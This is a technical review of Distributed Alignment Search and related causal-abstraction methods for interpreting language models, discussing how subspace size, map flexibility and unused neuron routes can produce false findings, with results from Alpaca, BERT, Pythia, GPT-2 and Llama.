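The loss function in the Boundless DAS paper does not penalize large subspaces. The code in Stanford NLP's *Boundless DAS*, a tutorial for the published software, adds the boundary values to the loss, so widening the subspace increases the penalty. The learned dimension k therefore depends on both fit and size, and a different penalty could give a different k.

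Wu and colleagues examined 100 training runs. In the runs where the subspace did not shrink to nothing, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions, and IIA stayed stable while the subspace shrank. That is still a lot of dimensions for a variable with two values. The result shows that a subspace of this size is enough, but a smaller one might have worked too. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs*, a summary of the project, reports that the scores come from a held-out test set, which makes them more reliable than those from 2023.

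### A large subspace that failed

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton also used Boundless DAS to search for the carry digit in two versions of the language model Olmo-3-7B, but the subspaces stayed wide and scored poorly. Dalton chose pairs of addition problems in which changing the carry into one column should change exactly one digit of the answer. A swap that does nothing therefore scores zero, rather than the roughly 50% it would score on a balanced yes-or-no task.

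Training used 1,024 pairs, and selecting among four layers, two positions and three seeds used another 256. The table shows the results for the two selected subspaces, both at layer 7.

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Learned k, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| IIA on the 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on 64 new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| New pairs with all other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

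The last two IIA scores correspond to one and eight successes out of 64 pairs. These scores are weak evidence that the models have no carry variable, because training could easily have found a subspace that works only for the training pairs. A subspace of 2,137 dimensions has about 4.2 million free parameters, roughly 4,000 for every training pair.

Dalton also replaced entire activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the relevant digit. This did not produce the complete predicted answer for any of the 64 pairs. Lack of training data can't explain that failure, because whole-state patching has no learned parameters. But it copies other information along with the carry, which may have changed the answer. Dalton's possible explanations include a carry spread over more tokens or layers, a nonlinear representation, and a model that does not compute carries in the assumed way.

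### A sweep that peaked at a few dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DAS to test how many dimensions represent whether an answer is correct on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Swapping k dimensions between a correct and an incorrect answer should flip the predicted correctness. They tried nine values of k from 1 to 32 and scored each by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

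| Model | Best k | AUC at best k | AUC at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models. The sweep shows that a few dimensions are enough for the best score, and that going straight to k = 32 would have gained nothing. The upper limit of five is harder to defend, because a 32-dimensional subspace could contain the best three directions plus 29 along which the activations barely differ, and score almost the same. The fall in score beyond the peak therefore probably has more to do with training than with the model. With more directions to fit and the same number of questions, the search finds a worse subspace.

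Cho and colleagues also found that their probes performed best with a few dimensions, and they give a similar explanation, that extra directions fit noise when labels are limited. If so, the best k should grow with the amount of data. It also depends on how the analysis is done. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the best probe used five dimensions in the main analysis and 12 in a second, simpler analysis, although its curve was nearly flat between eight and 12.

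These scores aren't comparable with IIA because an AUC measures how well a ranking separates two groups, not how often a swap changed what the model would write. Cho and colleagues also point out that they ran their causal tests only within each dataset's training partition, so they don't know whether the same few dimensions would matter on other kinds of question.

### DAS on untrained networks

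Geiger and colleagues tested how much of the score DAS could have produced from random structure, which a sweep on a trained network cannot show. They ran DAS on networks with random weights, which answered the equality task at chance. The input always had 16 numbers, four for each object, while the hidden layers varied in width. They expected wider layers to contain more random structure for DAS to exploit. Training the rotation raised IIA only once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026), an independent replication of the BERT experiment, puts the highest score at 0.64, for a hidden layer 256 times as wide as the input, or 4,096 units.

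Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This conclusion is well supported for their own equality experiment, where the trained networks had 16 or 32 units. DAS found nothing usable in random networks of those widths but reached 0.99 or 1.00 on the trained ones.

The replication calls the same result "already worrying" because the score rose gradually with width and language models are wide. An activation in Alpaca, for example, has 4,096 coordinates. Language models are at risk if width alone drives the rise, but less so if the ratio of width to input size does, because a prompt contains far more than 16 numbers. The experiment kept the input size fixed, so it can't show which explanation is right.

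Wu and colleagues tested a network of realistic size by applying Boundless DAS to the first layer of LLaMA-7B, the model underlying Alpaca, with random weights. On Alpaca's price task, the random model got almost nothing right because it hardly ever answered "yes" or "no". After they trained the rotation, IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the more common answer would score 66%.

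The rotation had therefore learned to push the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. It could just as well push the model towards "dog" and "give". The 69% score looks like an enormous effect next to the model's original score of nearly 0%, but it is close to the score from always giving the same answer.

The random model's IIA fell to 0% in all of Wu and colleagues' robustness checks. The trained Alpaca kept an IIA of 0.95 when they changed the price range and 0.83 when they added irrelevant text or replaced yes and no with True and False. They also moved the random model's rotation to a second random network, where it also scored 0%. That result is weak evidence that the structure was spurious, because a rotation fitted to one set of weights would probably fail on another even if it had found something real. Wu and colleagues conclude that the structure arose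 by chance and suspect that very large models are more prone to this.

### How much the BERT replication rules out

Geiger and colleagues did not run the untrained control on BERT, so the replication set out to run it. With k = 256 at layer 9, the replication's three seeds gave IIAs of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952, compared with 1.00 in the original. The seeds differ by up to 8 percentage points, twice the original rise from 0.96 at k = 64 to 1.00 at k = 256, so that rise is weak evidence that the larger subspace was better.

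On a BERT with random weights, IIA was 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 for k = 64, 128 and 256. The write-up describes these scores as well below chance, but a score reliably below chance would be strange, because even a rotation that always gave the same answer should get about half of a balanced test right.

The likely explanation is the metric. The write-up reports task performance as F1, which combines precision (how often the network is right when it gives a particular answer) and recall (the share of cases requiring that answer that it gets right). Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each answer. On a balanced test with two answers, a network that always gives the same one has an F1 of 0.67 for that answer and 0 for the other, which averages 0.333. Task performance in the replication is exactly 0.333 for every network with two or more randomised components, and the lowest IIA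 scores are also close to 0.33.

The replication adapts the original code, and Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a tutorial on the equality experiment, imports a scikit-learn function that reports both accuracy and macro-averaged F1. If the IIA figures are macro-averaged F1 scores too, a network would score 0.393, with 50% accuracy, by giving one answer to 92% of the swaps and the other answer to the remaining 8%, chosen at random. The random BERT would then be at chance rather than below it, and the small rise with k would not be meaningful.

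Even so, DAS found no alignment in the random BERT. It may have been unable to find one. A swap with one source copies part of s − b, and that part is perpendicular to the part left out. The patched activation therefore lies on a sphere with b and s at opposite points, so it is never further from the base than the source is. If a random network gives every input the same answer by a wide margin, no subspace can reach an activation that changes the answer, and DAS would fail however prone it was to false findings. A more demanding control would first adjust the random network's classifier so that both answers are about equally common.

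The write-up also argues that BERT's proportions are more favourable than those in the 2023 test, because BERT has 768 coordinates and the subspace has 256 dimensions. But this compares width with the subspace dimension k, while the 2023 test compared width with input size.

A second check randomised the trained BERT step by step from the top down.

| Randomised so far | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
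| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |

IIA stayed between 0.33 and 0.42 when still more layers were randomised. The overall decline reasonably supports the replication's conclusion that DAS depends on what the network has learned, both at the layer where the swap happens and in the later layers that use its output.

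The fourth row deserves more attention than the write-up gives it. With layers 10 and 11 randomised, the network could no longer do the task and gave nearly every sentence pair the same answer. IIA was still about 0.70, which would be impossible if the swaps produced only that answer, so some swaps must have produced an answer that the network almost never gave to a real input. Layer 9 was intact and still held information about the words, and the random layers above it happened to respond to some of the patched activations. A network that certainly doesn't run the hypothesised program can thus reach an IIA of 0.70, perhaps because the swaps create states that no input produces.

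The third check kept the trained network and shuffled the predicted answers among the pairs. IIA was 0.507, and 0.503 when two random variables replaced negation and word relation. Any rotation would score near chance against shuffled answers on new pairs, even one that had memorised its training data. The training loss, which is more informative, was 77 for the correct hypothesis, 680 for the shuffled answers and 2,373 for the random variables. Five passes through the data were therefore not enough to fit arbitrary answers, despite the number of free parameters. Longer training might fit more of them.

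According to the write-up, these hypotheses were obviously wrong, and a plausible rival would be a stronger test. The original BERT experiment included such a rival, the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of a word. At layer 9, this hypothesis had an IIA between 0.93 and 0.96, compared with 1.00 for the hypothesis that the network stores the relation between the two words. A control that scores 0.507 rules out arbitrary hypotheses but doesn't help choose between these two.

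## Limit the complexity of the map itself

Every search in the dimension sweeps used a rotation. The patched activation was therefore always b + P(s − b), and training could change it only by choosing a different subspace. A swap can instead use any invertible map. The researcher applies the map to both activations, swaps k of the resulting coordinates and applies the inverse. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, so the test can't show which of these algorithms a network uses. Their invertible maps reached an IIA of 100% even on untrained language models.

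### How a map can look up the answer

A layer with two coordinates illustrates the idea of the proof. If the possible inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each produces a different activation, the map can send the activation of input i to the pair (i, i). Replacing the first coordinate of base input 3 with that of source input 7 then gives (7, 3).

No single input produces (7, 3), so the inverse map can send it to any activation not already taken. The pair also identifies both inputs, and so determines the answer the hypothesised algorithm gives for them. The inverse map can then return an activation from which the later layers produce that answer. As long as the network can produce each answer, doing this for every pair yields an IIA of 100%, because the map itself acts as a lookup table for the algorithm.

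The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer for algorithms with several variables. Each variable gets a single coordinate, so keeping k at 1 doesn't rule the construction out. A rotation can't work this way because, once the subspace is fixed, b and s determine the patched activation, and training can't correct the result for one pair without affecting others.

| Assumption | What it means | When it holds |
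|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | The possible inputs can be numbered | Text and digital images |
| No lost information | Different inputs have different activations at every layer | With probability 1 in untrained transformers, if numbers have unlimited precision |
| Every answer is reachable | At each layer, some activation leads to each possible answer | Usually, though a large vocabulary can break it |
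| Enough room | Each variable can have its own coordinate, in the right order, with one left over in every layer | Most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| The network solves the task | Its normal answers are correct | Only in networks that have learned the task |

The first and third assumptions together keep the map invertible. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many swaps, while a continuous range of activations leads to each answer, so each swap can have a different activation.

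The last assumption matters only for runs without a swap, where the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its normal answer. IIA usually excludes those runs, so a lookup map can score 100% even on a network that fails the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that many expected that causal requirements would block such arguments. The theorem shows that a causal requirement is not enough when the map is unrestricted.

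### Training flexible maps on small networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map in practice. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap. The second kind is an orthogonal matrix, as in standard DAS. The third is a reversible network, which splits the activation into two halves, u and v. Each of its layers computes

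u′ = u + F(v) and v′ = v + G(u′),

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(u′) from v′ recovers v, and subtracting F(v) from u′ then recovers u. The layer is therefore invertible however complicated F and G are. Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more complex while d and k stay the same.

On the equality task, with a network 16 units wide, IIA under the orthogonal maps fell sharply by the third layer, as is familiar. Under a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was close to 100% at every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network stores the relations. Sutter and colleagues also varied both k and the hidden size of a one-layer reversible map, and IIA rose with each. On an untrained network, the best of five runs with the most complex map had an IIA above 80%.

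For one hypothesis, that the network stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When the reversible map was trained on 1.28 million examples, its IIA did not exceed 55% even on those examples. When it was trained on only 1,000, its IIA on them exceeded 99%. The map evidently had enough capacity to memorize 1,000 examples but not 1.28 million.

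The information was still there, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activation, but it was hard to extract. In the third layer, the closest activations that agreed on both relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest that disagreed. A map that identifies individual inputs must magnify these differences.

Sutter and colleagues ran the most direct test on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm (And-Or-And) computes "first and middle" and "middle and last", then combines them with "or". The other (And-Or) computes "first or last", then combines that with the middle pair using "and". The two always give the same answer, so only interventions can distinguish them. They trained one network to use each algorithm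 in its second layer, then ran the search for both algorithms.

| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Orthogonal | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| And-Or | Orthogonal | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |
| Either | Reversible | close to 1.00 | close to 1.00 |

The orthogonal map identified the right algorithm both times. With the reversible map, a researcher could have "confirmed" either one.

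### Language models that never learned the task

Sutter and colleagues then studied indirect object identification. When a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesis is that the model stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If so, replacing the stored order with ABAB from another sentence should change the answer to "Kristi". Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on a million swaps, each replacing half the coordinates at a middle layer, in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

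Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the reversible map reached 100% IIA on untrained models of all four sizes. The map did somewhat worse on the two smaller models after full training, perhaps because their activations had by then become concentrated in a few directions.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The complexity of the map needed for a high IIA fell as training went on:

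| Map | IIA over the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Orthogonal | Near-perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

These maps can be hard to train, so a low score may not mean that no good alignment exists. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Someone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the map could not find an alignment in the untrained model. The search can also fail on trained models. It found no good alignment for one of five further versions of the largest model, trained from different random seeds, although that version had learned the task.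 Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned the map's training well enough.

### Why new names exposed the map

These scores came from held-out sentences, so the maps had not simply memorised the training sentences. But the same names appeared in the training and test sets. Since random weights don't erase the input, a flexible map can learn to identify the names, compute their order itself and move the activation to a point where the model prefers the required name. This would also work on new sentences with the same names.

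Such a skill fails on unfamiliar names, which explains the collapse in IIA when the training and test names differed. Sutter and colleagues ran that test at layer 12 of the largest model, using both the untrained and trained versions. On the trained model, the reversible map still aligned perfectly, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. The paper's main text reports only that the map fails to generalise, but the appendix shows that this happened on the untrained model. Using different names for training and testing therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which the ordinary test set could not do.

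Testing on new items, such as new names, can catch a map that has learned facts about particular items, but a map that has learned a general rule can still pass. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so almost every test example already contains objects that were not in the map's training data. The reversible map still exceeded 80% on an untrained network, apparently because it had learned how to compare any two vectors drawn from the same range.

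### The case for linear maps

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the lookup construction, and in the networks trained to use a known algorithm, orthogonal maps picked out the right one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a separate reason, which is that later parts of the system can probably also read linearly decodable information easily. The paper also defines implementation relative to a class of maps, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it names the class.

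Sutter and colleagues are less sure that linearity can be justified. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the orthogonal maps' scores followed the model's accuracy, but admit they "cannot make this intuition formal". The scores also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that orthogonal maps too can learn part of the task. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise accepting some tradeoff between accuracy and complexity.

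Some features may well be nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who studied small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction stores the symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lie on one line, so no linear subspace contains one without the other. A search restricted to rotations would miss this structure.

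Other common examples are weaker evidence against rotations. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation with k = 2 can capture it, and a helix needs only a few more dimensions. These examples rule out requiring every feature to be a single direction, which is a much narrower restriction than linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that no causal variable was known to have a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

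Researchers already use nonlinear maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes two nonlinear extensions of DAS whose best layers had IIAs between 78% and 100%. Given the Pythia results, such scores need to be compared with an untrained baseline. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses invertible nonlinear maps to steer a model by changing a coordinate of the mapped activation and mapping the result back.

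Linear maps still allow some false findings, as the three-neuron network that copies a number showed. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar false link between two unrelated concepts. Its hypothetical example is a language model with an extra, disconnected neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. A swap that mixes this neuron with the direction that controls verb number can turn "is" into "are" when the source mentions a woman, so gender seems to control verb number. The paper also reports such links in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

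### Trading accuracy against complexity

Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalize their complexity. In the Pythia results, an eight-layer map fits the model at any stage of training, so its score carries almost no information. The smallest map that fits perfectly gets simpler as the model learns, which suggests that its complexity could be a more useful measure. It is hard to decide how simple a map must be, however. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers debated the same question about probes and never settled it, despite proposing several measures of complexity.

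A better score cannot replace a limit on the map's complexity. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested over thirty metrics on systems with known correct explanations, from ideal gases to a computer chip. IIA detected only two of six planted errors, partly because it checks only the output. The paper's own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It can also check intermediate variables, and it disturbs the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation. But the paper states that this metric does not stop a researcher from choosing a map complex enough to pass.

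Researchers can combine a simple map with demanding tests. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) responds to the theorem by restricting DAS to a linear subspace and reporting only how far its score exceeds that of cruder swaps. It also tests whether the subspace transfers to other types of problem, and whether subspaces trained for reporting and for reasoning affect only their own task. An overfitted direction would be unlikely to pass both tests, so adding them gives a stronger reply to the theorem than linearity alone.

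### When a learned alignment is identifiable

The theorem also bears on identifiability, which *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) describes as whether the model or the recovery procedure determines the result. With unrestricted maps, the procedure determines it, because the same network aligns with any algorithm the researcher proposes. Restricting the maps narrows the range of results but may still leave more than one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment is not unique even for a given network and algorithm. That paper requires linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which also prevents them from magnifying tiny differences between activations.

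*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests the easier question of whether probes, sparse autoencoders and DAS find equivalent features. Agreement would show that the result doesn't depend on one procedure, though several methods could make the same mistake.

Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, if a concept occupies a block of several coordinates, two training runs may encode it differently within that block. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out which changes of coordinates preserve a correct alignment when each concept depends on its own block and interventions replace whole blocks. Any invertible change within a block preserves the alignment, even if it is highly nonlinear. So does reordering the coordinates, provided the researcher keeps track of which ones belong to which concept. Every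 other transformation breaks at least one alignment that the same blocks could support.

Two bits, X1 and X2, illustrate the problem with mixing blocks. Suppose each bit is its own block, and replace X1 with Y1, the exclusive-or of the two, while Y2 stays equal to X2. Setting X1 to 0, which used to mean writing a constant into one coordinate, now means copying Y2 into Y1, so the operation depends on the other block. Reading X1 now also requires both coordinates.

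This result shows that the danger is mixing the correct blocks, which even a linear map can do. A nonlinear map that stays within those blocks does no harm. The lookup map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case of mixing, because each of its coordinates identifies the entire input.

Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on small autoencoders trained on artificial data with two known blocks. They fitted a map from each block of a reference model to the matching block of a second model, then used these maps to transfer edits. In the four of ten models that passed their quality check, the edited outputs had a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The data had the same block structure as the autoencoders, and Zaghw and colleagues used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. For a language model, the blocks are not given in advance,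 and the theorem doesn't show how to find them.

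## Test whether the subspace uses a route the network uses

Restricting the map to a rotation prevents it from working as a lookup table, but a rotation can still combine two directions that are unrelated when the network runs normally. In the three-neuron network that copies a number, swapping values along such a combined direction changed the output through a neuron that is otherwise always zero. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, using a one-dimensional subspace and test sentences that differed from the training sentences.

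### How one direction can open an unused route

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 for inputs of one class and +1 for inputs of the other, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second determines what the layer contributes to the output, but it is 0 for every input. The layer therefore does nothing to distinguish the classes. A researcher takes a base with activation (−1, 0) and a source with activation (1, 0) and tries several swaps:

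| What the swap copies | Patched activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The reading along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal is the direction (1, 1)/√2. The base's reading along it is −0.71 and the source's is 0.71, so the swap moves the base 1.41 along the diagonal. This adds 1 to each coordinate, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). If the base and source are exchanged, the swap turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). In both cases, the contribution has the sign of the source's class, as if the layer stored the class along the diagonal.

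As in the three-neuron network, the diagonal gets its variation from one coordinate and its influence from another. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. For a direction at an angle φ to the first coordinate, the contribution is sin 2φ, which is 0.34 at 10° and peaks at 45°. The score rises all the way to the diagonal, so gradient descent can find it easily.

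To detect such a direction, they remove its disconnected part and swap along what is left. In this example, only the second coordinate is left, and it is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

### A direction in GPT-2 that should not work

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model must name the recipient. Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand how the model does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second. They write this into the residual stream, a 768-dimensional vector that every layer reads and adds to. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use that information to pick the other name.

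The MLP of layer 8, a small feedforward network with 3,072 neurons, lies between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS with k = 1 on the MLP's neurons and, separately, on the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both learned directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the other name (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). A reduction above 100% means that the log odds favor the other name on average. The last column gives the share of swaps after which the model assigned the other name a higher probability.

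| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

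Replacing all 3,072 neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but replacing one direction among them removed almost half of it. Most of that reduction depended on the direction's disconnected part. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the two-coordinate example. A 100-dimensional subspace had a similar but slightly stronger effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

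The evidence that the network uses the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions. An unused route is also less likely there, because everything earlier layers contribute at that token passes through the residual stream.

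### Why wide layers supply these directions

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later. The neurons take their input from the residual stream and respond to the information it carries, and some of the resulting variation is likely to fall in these disconnected dimensions. The other dimensions can write to the residual stream, including along directions that later heads read. Combining one suitable direction from each group is enough to produce a misleading direction.

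Makelov and colleagues conclude that such a direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that exchange a feature. Setting k to 1 doesn't prevent this, because the search for that one direction still covers all 3,072 dimensions.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping the activation along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and replacing the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also studied ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, and showed that its edits are roughly equivalent to interventions on a single direction. Without the disconnected part, those interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. This may explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that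 such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### The case against calling it an illusion

In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues accept the algebra but argue that overlap with disconnected directions is an ordinary consequence of geometry. Earlier layers determine the directions along which activations vary, and these need not be orthogonal to the directions that have no effect on later layers. A genuine representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, and removing it may weaken the swap.

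They demonstrate this with the three-neuron network, whose hidden values are (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Both sides accept the third neuron as the genuine route. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising the third neuron by 0.8 while lowering the second by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source, swapping along the full direction gives 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along the remainder gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the genuine route.

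That calculation leaves the remainder at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before swapping. Rescaling restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the result even worse. The test still fails in this network because the misleading direction that mixes the first two neurons also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has a single output number, so both remainders lie along the same line. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one only 20%.

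Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher comparing the two would have correctly chosen the residual stream. They add that a large percentage change in log odds can mean very little, since a drop in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% is enough to halve the log odds.

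However, GPT-2's preference is much stronger than that, averaging about 33 to 1. Halving it on the log scale leaves roughly 6 to 1, which is a large shift for a component that supposedly does nothing. Makelov and colleagues argue that models often spread a signal over several components, and three shifts of this size together would change the answer.

The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the network returns the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

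The disagreement is about what a successful swap is evidence of. Wu and colleagues claim only that a hypothesis describes the network under the interventions performed, and they would treat even an unusual route as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the network uses for the variable when nobody intervenes, and replacing the whole MLP suggests that this route doesn't go through the MLP.

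No swap can fully settle whether the network uses a route, because the answer also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a researcher describes the two-coordinate layer by its diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each diagonal stores the class and affects the output, but the two effects cancel exactly. Makelov and colleagues reject such a description for real models because they find it implausible that every MLP along the way would contain a pair of representations that cancel.

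### Parasite features

The MLP direction rarely changed the answer, and the fact directions had only one training example each. The best example in *Parasite Features* has neither problem. Sutter and colleagues trained on 34,400 pairs and reached at least 96.6% accuracy on new ones.

A parasite feature combines two directions. Activations for inputs with and without some property lie on opposite sides of zero along the discriminative direction. Moving an activation far enough along the steering direction changes the output in a predictable way. Unlike a disconnected direction, the discriminative direction may hold information that the network uses for something else. The steering direction need not be dormant, because the network may use it on other inputs. The parasite feature is spurious because the network doesn't use the property to control that output.

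Sutter and colleagues prove under what conditions an invertible linear map can connect the two. Unlike a rotation, which reads and writes along the same direction, a general linear map can read the difference between source and base along one direction, scale it, and write the result along another. The scaling factor must be large enough that every swap between classes changes the output, but small enough that no swap within a class does.

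For example, suppose the readings along the discriminative direction are between 1 and 1.2 for one class and between −1.2 and −1 for the other. Along the steering direction, every activation has a reading between 2 and 3 in size, and the output is fixed once the reading passes 1 or −1. A swap between classes has a difference of at least 2 to work with and may have to move a reading from 3 to below −1, so the factor must exceed 2. A swap within a class has a difference of at most 0.2 and must not move a reading from 2 to below 1, so the factor must stay under 5. Any factor between 2 and 5 works. In the paper's notation, the condition is

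gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc),

which here is 1/0.2 > (3 + 1)/2, or 5 > 2.

A second theorem shows that rotations are also vulnerable, but less so, because they can't amplify the difference and pass on only half of it. With the same steering readings, the two classes would have to lie more than 4 from zero instead of 1, and each class would also have to be tightly bunched.

The proofs also need a condition that the theorems do not state. The network's normal answers must already match the hypothesis, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. A model that adds correctly meets this condition, but the model in one of the paper's two main tasks does not. The hypothesis for that task is that a subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, which is true of neither English nor the model. For this task, Sutter and colleagues required only that swaps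 within a gender leave the odds unchanged.

### Gender controls verbs, and a carry adds seven

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation, applies a linear transformation to the first two coordinates, and then swaps one of them. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb on new sentences. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation with k = 1 did about as well as the more flexible map and, at its best layer, made the intended verb form about 13 times as likely relative to the other.

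That finding is harmless in practice because nobody would propose that gender controls verb number. The addition task is more worrying because its hypothesis is reasonable and comes from a published benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, the ones digits produce a carry. Replacing that carry with the value from 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work failed to find a carry variable using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found one at layer 20.

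Three further results suggest that this carry feature is a parasite:

- Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. Every version reached at least 96.6%. A model that adds correctly can't be using a carry that adds 7.
- They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. The presence of a carry varied along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, the effect of a subject's number on its verb, the natural activations already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verb forms.
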